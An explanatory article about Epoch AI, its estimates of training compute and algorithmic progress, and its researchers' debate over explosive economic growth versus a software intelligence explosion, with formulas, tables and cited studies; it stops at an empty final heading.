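# Epoch AI and its compute-centric, gradualist outlook on AI progress

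## What is Epoch AI, and why does it measure computing power?

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that collects data on artificial intelligence and uses it to forecast how the technology will develop. It is best known for tracking how much computation goes into AI models. Several of its researchers have also argued that AI will transform the economy by spreading through one kind of work after another over years or decades, rather than through a sudden leap by a machine that improves itself. Epoch has no official position on this and its staff disagree, but people on every side of the argument rely on its measurements.

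The project began in 2021 with volunteers who recorded the details of hundreds of machine learning models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. Seven people turned it into an organisation, Epoch AI, in 2022: Jaime Sevilla, its director, with Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. At launch, they aimed to forecast "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, was their fiscal sponsor, and they worked closely with Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that also funded them.

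Epoch AI still depends on donors, and it sells research and model evaluations to companies and governments. One such arrangement, OpenAI's funding of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, later caused a dispute. In 2025 Epoch raised more than ten million dollars. It gives its data away: a database of over 3,200 AI systems since 1950, records of chip sales, benchmark results, polls, and a catalogue of data centres compiled partly from satellite images. It also runs a newsletter, Gradient Updates, in which staff members argue for their own opinions.

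### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date.

Epoch counts computing operations because ability is hard to measure over long periods, since a benchmark that was hard three years ago may be uninformative today. Computation is a physical quantity with a price, and outsiders can often estimate it. It also matters a great deal to AI progress, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) describes as "dominated by scale" because more compute, power and data have consistently gone with better performance.

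There are two ways to make the estimate. If the developer has disclosed the design, one can count. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token every active parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) takes part in one multiplication and one addition. That makes two operations. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and costs about twice as much again, so the rule of thumb is

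training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the fraction of top speed that the chips actually reach. Ten thousand chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. Utilisation is the most uncertain of these numbers. If it could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, the highest estimate is about 1.7 times the lowest, and any uncertainty about the chip count widens that range.

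Both methods often rely on guesses because the leading companies no longer publish the inputs. Hannah Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, urges them to release the training compute for each model, a number they already have. Until they do, an estimate for a closed model can be several times too high or too low. Trends are more reliable than single estimates. When compute grows 5× a year, a 3× error misplaces a model by about eight months, and such errors partly cancel across many models. They do not cancel if every estimate omits the same thing, such as the compute used in later stages of training.

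### Five times a year

The founders' best-known early study, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), plotted the training compute of more than a hundred models against their dates. Before about 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, roughly the pace at which chips improved. After deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) took over, it doubled about every six months. In late 2015, companies began building some very large models that used ten to a hundred times more compute than models on the trend.

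If training compute doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year, so a doubling time of 20 months means about 1.5× a year and one of six months means 4×. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which later extended the data, put growth at 4 to 5× a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6×, which means doubling every 5.2 months. The largest known training run in its data is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 1,600 times the compute used for GPT-3.

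Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5× a year, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives growth of 5.2× a year, close to the full rate.

Chip supply grows more slowly. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5× a year, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a higher figure, 3.3× a year since 2022, for the total stock of chips. Both figures can be right for now, but if the computing power added each quarter keeps growing at 2.5× a year, growth in the stock must eventually slow to the same rate.

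The largest training runs are growing about twice as fast as the supply of new chips, which cannot go on indefinitely. Josh You explained in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (May 2026) that the top labs had been able to outpace the supply because others held most AI compute, so the labs could take a growing share. Within a few years they may hold so much of it that their growth is limited by growth in total production. Speeding up production would be hard, because capital spending on AI is already near a trillion dollars a year.

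Sevilla and colleagues had examined the physical side in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024). They judged a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP likely to be feasible by the end of the decade, and considered four limits:

- Power: a single site can draw only so much electricity, though a developer can spread a run over several sites.
- Chips: factories need time to expand, especially for advanced packaging and high-speed memory.
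- Data: larger models need more training material.
- Latency: a network's layers must work in sequence and the chips must exchange results between steps, so each step takes some minimum time and a run of a few months can contain only so many.

They expected power and chips to limit growth in training compute first, and latency last. If training compute grew 5× a year from Grok 4's level in July 2025, it would reach their figure in early 2029.

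Epoch still expects the trends to hold through 2030. It finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and that the largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Finance may be a tighter limit than any of the four. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 estimate by Juniewicz that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. The buildout would then depend on borrowing or other investors' money.

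*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2022, revised in 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and projected that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. That period has begun. Developers have meanwhile turned to synthetic text, which AI models write, and to reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic grading. Even if the forecast is right about human text, running out of it may not put a ceiling on training.

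### Effective compute

AI progress depends on algorithms as well as hardware. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from these improvements since a base year. If methods have become ten times as efficient since then, a training run of 10^25 FLOP is equivalent to a run of 10^26 FLOP with base-year methods.

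Ho and colleagues made the standard estimate of how fast algorithms improve in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They gathered over 200 results from language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation in which errors at predicting text fall as parameters and data increase, and each parameter and unit of data becomes more effective every year. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew about 2.8× a year (2^(12/8)). Their range of 5 to 14 months implies growth of between 5.3× and 1.8× a year. Even so, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* concludes that better algorithms mattered less than scaling compute over the decade.

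Ho has since raised the estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), he guessed about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and said the guess might change from day to day. It includes progress in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers train it to follow instructions and reason. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a higher estimate of 16 to 60×, based on the cheapest model to reach each level of ability between 2023 and 2025. That measures how quickly other developers can match an existing result, which may be easier than achieving it first.

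Each of these, multiplied by 5× for training compute, gives a growth rate for effective compute:

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Effective compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.83× | about 14× |
| Ho's 2026 guess, low end | 2× | 10× |
| Ho's 2026 guess, centre | 10× | 50× |
| Ho's 2026 guess, high end | 50× | 250× |
| MIRI, catch-up progress | 16–60× | 80–300× |

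Over three years, 14× a year compounds to about 2,700×, and 50× a year compounds to 125,000×. Nearly all of that difference comes from the algorithmic term, which nobody observes directly. Analysts infer it by subtracting the effect of compute from the total improvement, much as economists infer productivity from the growth that labour and capital don't explain.

The subtraction can go wrong because the 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which Ho now describes as clearly false. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, it is hard to separate the effects of compute and methods statistically. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the study's, and Ho concedes that the objection is potentially devastating. He still thinks "several times per year" is reasonable, because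 different approaches give similar estimates. One of his checks compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that used the same amount of training compute and scored far higher on a test of general knowledge. The gap implies growth of 2 to 5× a year.

### When the gain depends on scale

Multiplying the two terms assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. Neil Thompson of MIT, who co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 study, advised Epoch at its founding.

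They began with small Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, and removed post-2017 improvements to measure how much more compute the models needed without each one. Most individual improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 2×. At around 10^15 FLOP, the combined gain from all the innovations they tested, plus estimates from the literature for those they had not, was about 76×, whereas the 2024 study had found 22,000×.

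Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers displaced, at a range of sizes. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error falls with compute C as a·C^(−α) for the LSTM and b·C^(−β) for the Transformer. Setting the two errors equal gives an efficiency gain for the Transformer proportional to C^(1−α/β). This gain is constant if the exponents are equal, as the effective-compute formula requires, but grows with compute if β is larger than α. They found that it grew. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times at a more demanding one. The gains from post-2017 refinements to the Transformer showed almost no such growth.

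The curves imply a total gain of 3,360× when extended to 2023 budgets of about 10^22 FLOP. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 comes from "Chinchilla" scaling, the 2022 finding that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion, whereas the earlier rule had favoured parameters. Together the two account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. On this reading, the steady algorithmic trend largely reflects growth in compute, because laboratories made two large discoveries and then gained more from them each time they built a bigger model.

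The measured rate of efficiency improvement also depends on the baseline. For example, a series of growing mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network to process each token, improves in efficiency by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs. The same models have a constant 2× advantage over ordinary Transformers, so their growth rate against that baseline is zero.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the usual equation, C = A·T, where C is capability, A is algorithms and T is training compute, is wrong if A's value depends on T. In the extreme case of such dependence, better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them, so chips would limit how far research on software alone could go.

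This is a serious problem for the multiplication in the table, though the evidence for it is thin at large scales. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and Ho calls it heroic to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. He accepts that scale-dependence explains part of the measured progress but gives at least as much weight to data. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), had argued that developers gained most by replacing raw web text with filtered and synthetic material aimed at the skills they wanted. Such gains can be large with distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs. DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's performance for 3% of the compute. Data also explains, as scale-dependence cannot, why models improved a good deal in the year before Ho wrote even though training compute barely grew.

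Tom Davidson, another of Epoch's original advisers, thinks the distortion is small if one compares models a year apart. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model on 10^25 FLOP one year and another on 3 × 10^25 the next. The first year's methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, so the gain appears to be about 3×. If the company ran the new methods on the first year's budget, the gain might be 2.5×. The distortion becomes large only when the baseline is many years and several orders of magnitude away, as it is with the LSTM. Only the companies can show whether real numbers look like his, and he asks them to publish the data.

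### From compute to capability

Effective compute is still an input. To measure output, Epoch uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. A statistical model estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by fitting them to the observed results, which allows comparisons between AI models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

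Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, holds the record score of 174. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. Epoch had just switched to a Bayesian scoring method, which directly gives probabilities, such as a 72% chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

The index is a good test of whether growth in computing power explains AI progress, and by that test the explanation is incomplete. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier has gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason at length before answering. Epoch fits a single growth rate, 5× a year, to training compute since 2020, so something other than bigger training runs must have caused the acceleration.

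Epoch's Yafah Edelman and three colleagues explained in September 2025 that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. They predicted that GPT-6 would probably reverse this. Ho and Arden Berg estimated that reasoning was as large an improvement as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks. But reasoning requires more inference, the computation a model performs each time someone uses it. A count of training operations doesn't include inference.

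Epoch has also begun to measure inference. Its paper *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) calculates how fast the world's newest Nvidia chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large open model. It estimates the time needed for the arithmetic and for moving data through memory, uses whichever is slower, and corrects the result against 111 real tests. The chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on how much text the model has to keep in view. Supply was growing 3.4× a year and demand, by rough proxies, about 10×. If both rates held, the ratio of demand to supply would roughly triple every year. Access to the largest models would likely become more expensive, and ordinary users would move to smaller ones.

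That work also showed the limits of the FLOP as a unit, since generating text often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. Jason Li built an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips, and in November 2026 found that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6×. The result appears in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

A high score on the index also does not show how much work a model can take over. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises an experiment from the same month in which Kelly Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the index.

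## Why might AI make the economy grow explosively, and why do economists doubt it?

World output grows about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Some researchers think that AI able to do most human work could cause "explosive growth" of 30% a year or more, doubling output in under three years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) made the case for it in *Explosive growth from AI automation* and weighed nine objections. Ege Erdil was then a researcher at Epoch, and Tamay Besiroglu was one of its founders.

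### Workers that money can buy

Their argument starts with the fact that companies can spend their profits on more machines, but investment can't quickly produce more people. If AI could do a worker's job, companies could expand their workforce by buying chips.

Economists often describe output with a production function such as

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α),

where Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour and A is productivity, which reflects the state of technology. The exponent α is usually about a third; take 0.35. Ten times the capital alone gives 10^0.35, or about 2.2 times the output, because the new machines have too few people to work with. Ten times the capital and ten times the labour gives ten times the output.

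That does not count new ideas. A larger workforce includes more researchers, and everyone can use a discovery once somebody has made it. But ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that productivity eventually rises in proportion to research effort raised to the power 0.32. Ten times the research would therefore about double productivity, and ten times as much of every input would yield about 21 times the output. If people reinvest the gains, each doubling of output comes sooner than the last.

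This acceleration doesn't require every input to grow. Suppose that, without any new ideas, multiplying all the inputs that investment can increase by ten multiplies output by 10^d. Growth speeds up if d + 0.32 is greater than 1, so d only has to be above 0.68. An economy somewhat short of land could therefore still accelerate.

Erdil and Besiroglu find support in history. For thousands of years, better technology fed more people, who had more ideas, and economic growth sped up until the twentieth century, when it stopped accelerating as population growth slowed. They concede that the data on ancient growth are doubtful and that institutions may explain more of that growth than population does.

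They also show that growth could become explosive without new ideas if AI workers are cheap enough. If the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, they estimate that a human-equivalent AI worker would cost $15,000 at 2023 prices. Growth would then pass 30% a year if the economy invested about a fifth of its output, as many rich countries have done. But if the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, the worker would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast. Cheaper chips would reduce the investment needed. They leave out the cost of robots and assume that AI software is as efficient as the brain.

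### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu judged how likely each objection was to prevent explosive growth even if AI could do most or all human tasks.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | Countries would have to hold back together for decades, against huge incentives | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or other inputs will run short | Energy use could grow about 1,000-fold and built-up land nearly 100-fold | 10–33% |
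| Automation will be slow | It would probably take 30 to 40 years at most | 10–33% |
| AI will be too hard to control | This matters only if it leaves many tasks to humans | 10–33% |
| Statistics will miss the growth | Statistical agencies would adapt | 10–33% |
| Research will get too hard | More AI workers raise output even without new ideas | 1–10% |
| People will prefer human-made goods and services | They would have to prefer them for a very large share of tasks | 1–10% |
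| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | 1–10% |
| Physics sets limits | The economy is still far from them | 1–10% |

On regulation, they cite England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out, and by the 1840s the government had given up on the bans.

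Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", meaning 33–66%, if AI that can do most or all tasks arrives. They called anything below 20% unreasonably low. If the nine objections were independent, multiplying the midpoints of the ranges in the table would leave about a 24% chance that none of them succeeds. Their estimate is higher because they think the objections tend to succeed or fail together. If large numbers of AI workers are very good at solving problems, they argue, those workers will find ways around several obstacles at once. That is plausible, but much of their estimate depends on it.

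### Bottleneck tasks

Several of the objections share the worry that some work will still require humans. A bottleneck task is one that AI cannot do and that limits output however cheap all the other tasks become. How much it limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks are like left and right shoes, and having more of one does not make up for missing the other. The higher the elasticity, the less a shortage of one task matters.

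Take an elasticity of 0.5 and an economy with 100 equally important tasks. If x₁ is the amount of work done on the first task, and so on, output is

Y = 100 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀₀).

At the start every x is 1, so output is 1. If AI can then do 90 of the tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost, those 90 terms fall to zero and the other ten add up to 10, so output rises to 10. However good the AI gets at its 90 tasks, output can't rise any further while the amount of human work on the other ten stays the same.

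The result changes if the workers who used to do the 90 tasks move to the remaining ten. Each of those then gets ten times the labour, the ten terms add up to 1, and output is 100.

| Share of tasks automated | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4× | 2× |
| 50% | 2× | 4× |
| 90% | 10× | 100× |
| 99% | 100× | 10,000× |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks. This supports both sides of the argument, since it explains why growth might stay ordinary for a long time and then become extremely fast.

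Erdil and Besiroglu think bottlenecks are too weak to rule out explosive growth. They rely on studies that put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States at 0.45 to 0.87, though the elasticity between human tasks and AI tasks could differ. Even in their pessimistic case, with a quarter of tasks left to humans and an elasticity of one third, output rises eightfold. But that assumes workers move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. If they don't, the same formula gives only a doubling. An eightfold rise also has to happen in less than eight years to count as explosive, and retraining a large part of the workforce might take longer.

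### How GATE works

In 2025 Epoch published a computer model that combines these ideas with its research on compute. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. Investment buys compute. A dollar's worth of chips could do about 10^18 operations a year when they wrote. Research improves chips and algorithms, with diminishing returns, while expanding chip production in a hurry raises costs.
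2. Effective compute automates tasks. Some of it trains models, and bigger training runs let AI do more kinds of task. The rest runs "digital workers". Their number on any task is the compute devoted to it divided by the compute needed to match one human.
3. Automation raises output. Human and digital workers combine with capital and natural resources in a production function with bottlenecks.
4. Output funds more investment. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment so as to make households as well off as possible over time.

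Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which introduced the model to the public, reported that simulated investment in compute exceeded 10% of world output, about 50 times the actual level at the time. In the model, the economy gathered enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, and it grew at 2 to 20 times its usual rate during automation.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, were surprised by how early growth took off. With the default settings, including an elasticity of about 0.6, growth could exceed 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of tasks, and it passed 30% a year when AI had automated between 50% and 70% of them.

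These results depend heavily on how fast automation happens. At that elasticity, completely automating 30% of tasks and moving the workers to the remaining ones is like having 2.5 times as much labour. With the production function above and an unchanged capital stock, output would rise to about 1.8 times its original level. That is growth of 22% a year if it takes three years, but 2% a year if it takes thirty. The planner in GATE automates quickly by investing heavily up front, with $25 trillion in 2025 alone, because it expects AI to take over work that now earns people about $50 trillion a year in wages.

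The default settings also gave 23% world growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves called extremely unlikely. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, asked whether its makers were hallucinating.

Potlogea and Ho made three changes to try to make the model's predictions less extreme. In the revised model, companies captured less of the benefit of their research, investors thought AI was equally likely to stop at 30% of tasks or automate all of them, and displaced workers could not move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and became explosive near full automation. The first two changes reduced initial investment from 24% of world output to 15%, still far above anything in the real economy. They were not certain why the gap was so large, and acknowledged that investors might see something the model lacks.

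In the model's documentation, Epoch AI describes these numbers as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its forecasts, and considers the general patterns more reliable than the figures. The results depend heavily on the assumption that, with enough compute, AI can eventually do any task. The model also assumes that AI can do physical tasks without anyone having to build robots. Both assumptions favour fast growth, as does leaving out shortages of training data.

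Other omissions may make the model too cautious. It has no technological progress outside AI, so digital workers never invent a better battery or drug. A single planner makes every decision, so the model has no competing companies, and no wages or interest rates that economists could compare with real ones. People also can't take up kinds of work that don't yet exist, as they have after earlier waves of automation.

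### The sceptics' case

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, gets a far smaller number by starting from what AI can already do. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that companies could profitably use AI within ten years for about 4.6% of the economy's tasks, measured by value, and would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.66% rise in productivity over the decade. He puts the effect on American GDP, which also includes extra investment, at under 2%.

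This is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of a known tool. But it doesn't rebut Erdil and Besiroglu's probability, which applies only if AI becomes able to do most or all tasks. Acemoglu's ten-year estimate and their estimate for the century could both be right. Many economists go further than Acemoglu and are confident that explosive growth will never happen. Potlogea and Ho object to that confidence. They consider a probability below 1% by 2100 too low, and above 99% too high.

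Chad Jones of Stanford is the best-known defender of the bottleneck objection. In a talk summarised in the Hoover Institution's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, he asked whether growth could accelerate over the next two decades or whether bottlenecks sharply limit that possibility. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, his work with Christopher Tonetti, fits a growth model to the history of automation in the United States and finds that growth accelerates, but slowly. In the model, output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. The acceleration is slow because of "weak links", tasks that people still perform and that improve slowly while machines improve quickly at the rest.

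GATE has weak links too, so the disagreement is mostly about how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti use past automation as their guide. GATE uses trends in compute and an assumed relationship between compute and the share of tasks AI can do. Critics can fairly reply that nobody has measured that relationship.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI's abilities set the pace of its economic effects at all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a technology affects the economy only as fast as people and organisations can change how they work. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that adoption figures can be misleading. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative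 AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

Erdil and Besiroglu had answered an earlier version of this objection. Electricity and computers made workers more productive, they argued, but AI could replace workers altogether, which gives companies a much stronger reason to adopt it. They agreed that slow enough automation would prevent explosive growth, since a 10,000-fold increase in output spread evenly over 80 years is only about 12% a year. They thought such a long delay was implausible, judging by the compute that full automation would need. But that evidence is about when AI becomes able to do the work, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is about what happens afterwards. GATE can't settle this either, because it does not explicitly model how technologies spread through the economy, as Potlogea and Ho acknowledge.

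### What has happened by late 2026

Investment has grown enormously, but not to the scale in GATE. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects American spending of about $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. This averages 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent on its railway or telecommunications booms. The total is still less than half of what GATE's planner would have spent worldwide in 2025 alone.

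So far the spending has done little for American growth. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the economy with one that had no data centre boom. The boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Share prices also rose with the boom, which encourages people to spend, and including this effect brings the total to about 0.6%.

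These estimates cover only the demand that the boom creates, not any increase in what workers can produce with AI, which is what the explosive growth argument is about. Furman believes that such an increase has begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026). They find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent improvement in productivity probably has causes older than generative AI. This evidence does not suggest that the economy is about to grow by 23% next year. It is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it is also consistent with large gains coming late.

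The evidence on the supply of AI is more favourable to Epoch's argument. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost had fallen 47% every three months since 2023, or 13× a year. At that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost about 60 cents in two years. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compare this with DNA sequencing, whose price fell a quarter as fast.

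Other measures show smaller declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5 to 10× a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted the posted prices of thousands of models for quality and found that they roughly halved in a year. But the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because the amount of text reasoning models used per task grew faster than the price of text fell. Businesses care most about the cost of finished work, so the 13× figure probably overstates how quickly AI is becoming cheaper to use. Buyers may also be choosing better models instead of saving money with older ones.

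Epoch has also estimated how large an AI workforce the available chips could support. Jason Li's report, which *The Epoch Brief* summarised in October 2026, found that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. On cheaper models the number of agents could approach 2 billion. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu guessed that all the world's computing hardware could simulate at most 100 million workers.

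Investment can therefore multiply AI labour, as the argument requires. It is much less certain that AI can replace human labour, given that none of the six models Epoch tried on its own work in November met its standard for an employee. Cheaper agents don't make up for this. In the example with 100 tasks, if AI does ten times as much as people once did on each of its 90 tasks, and the workers don't change tasks, output is 5.3 times the original. Making that AI free and unlimited raises output to only 10 times the original. Automating half of the ten remaining tasks as well would raise it to 20 times.

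## Why have leading Epoch researchers expected gradual automation and not a sudden intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research, and the better systems that result do it faster still. In a software intelligence explosion, the gains come from better software running on roughly the chips that already exist. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and their Epoch colleague Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion was unlikely. They thought any explosive growth would come from gradual automation of the whole economy instead.

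In an interview that he and Erdil gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that year, Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines became far more powerful, but farming, transport, law and finance changed at the same time, and growth depended on all of these changes.

### Research and the rest of the economy

Erdil and Barnett made the economic argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). American labour productivity grew about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and they attributed 0.4 percentage points of that, about a fifth, to research and development. Around half came from giving workers more machines and buildings, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how. The US also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as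 on research labour. They concluded that an AI able to do any job would create most of its value in ordinary work.

Growth statistics may miss some of the benefits of research, since discoveries also help companies that didn't pay for them. Erdil and Barnett therefore assumed, as an extreme case, that R&D causes all productivity growth that extra capital doesn't explain. Even then, 1% more research would raise output by about 0.3%, half as much as 1% more labour would.

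This is a good argument about where AI companies will find customers. It is less relevant to whether there will be an intelligence explosion, because AI research is a tiny part of all R&D and could transform AI even if the average research project adds little to GDP.

They also argued that research is harder to automate than it looks. They took 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and guessed that only six, including just one of the five most important, required abstract reasoning alone. The tasks that required more included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They predicted that AI would automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully automate research.

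A medical scientist is a poor comparison for an AI researcher, who works almost entirely on a computer. Erdil told Patel that models did well on AI research tests made of compact problems with a clear score, such as repairing a scrambled model, but that real researchers work in large code bases from vague instructions. Besiroglu added that researchers must judge which ideas will make later discoveries possible.

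Both men relied on Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse. Evolution had a very long time to refine movement and perception, but almost none to refine the ability to play chess. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) wrote that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at tasks such as online research, where an AI agent must carry out many steps on its own.

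He expected that advantage to keep shrinking as AI moved on to the work people do best. The first systems able to do all remote work would then need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers they replaced. He calculated that, at the price trends of the time, spending $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains in 20 years.

### When software progress runs away

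If AI becomes able to do AI research, better software will let the same chips run more AI researchers, but new ideas will get harder to find. Researchers compare the two effects with a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is above 1, progress can accelerate without more chips.

Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research. It therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

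| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 16 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| 3rd | 22 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 4th | 29 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 5th | 39 months | 12 months | 6 months |

With r = 0.7, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes about a third longer than the last. With r = 1.3, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than seven years, so the process would have to run into some other limit first.

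Besiroglu told Patel that Epoch's estimates of r in several fields, including computer vision, language modelling and programs that solve logic problems, were ambiguous. Erdil and Barnett took them to mean that runaway progress would be about as likely as not if research needed only thinking.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill reviewed the evidence again in another Epoch article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all put substantial probability on values above 1, but the ranges are wide and include values below 1. The underlying data are also weak, because counting research papers misses ideas from other fields, and counting only a lab's own staff and chips misses what it learned from outside.

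Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from the labs' own inputs. They put the growth rate of compute at 1.3 a year and that of labour at 0.85, on a scale where 1.1 means tripling every year. If compute has two thirds of the weight, total research input grows at about 1.15. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, so r is just under 1. But in a software intelligence explosion, the chips are fixed and only labour grows. Because labour has only a third of the weight, the effective r falls to about 0.3.

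### Could a shortage of chips stop it?

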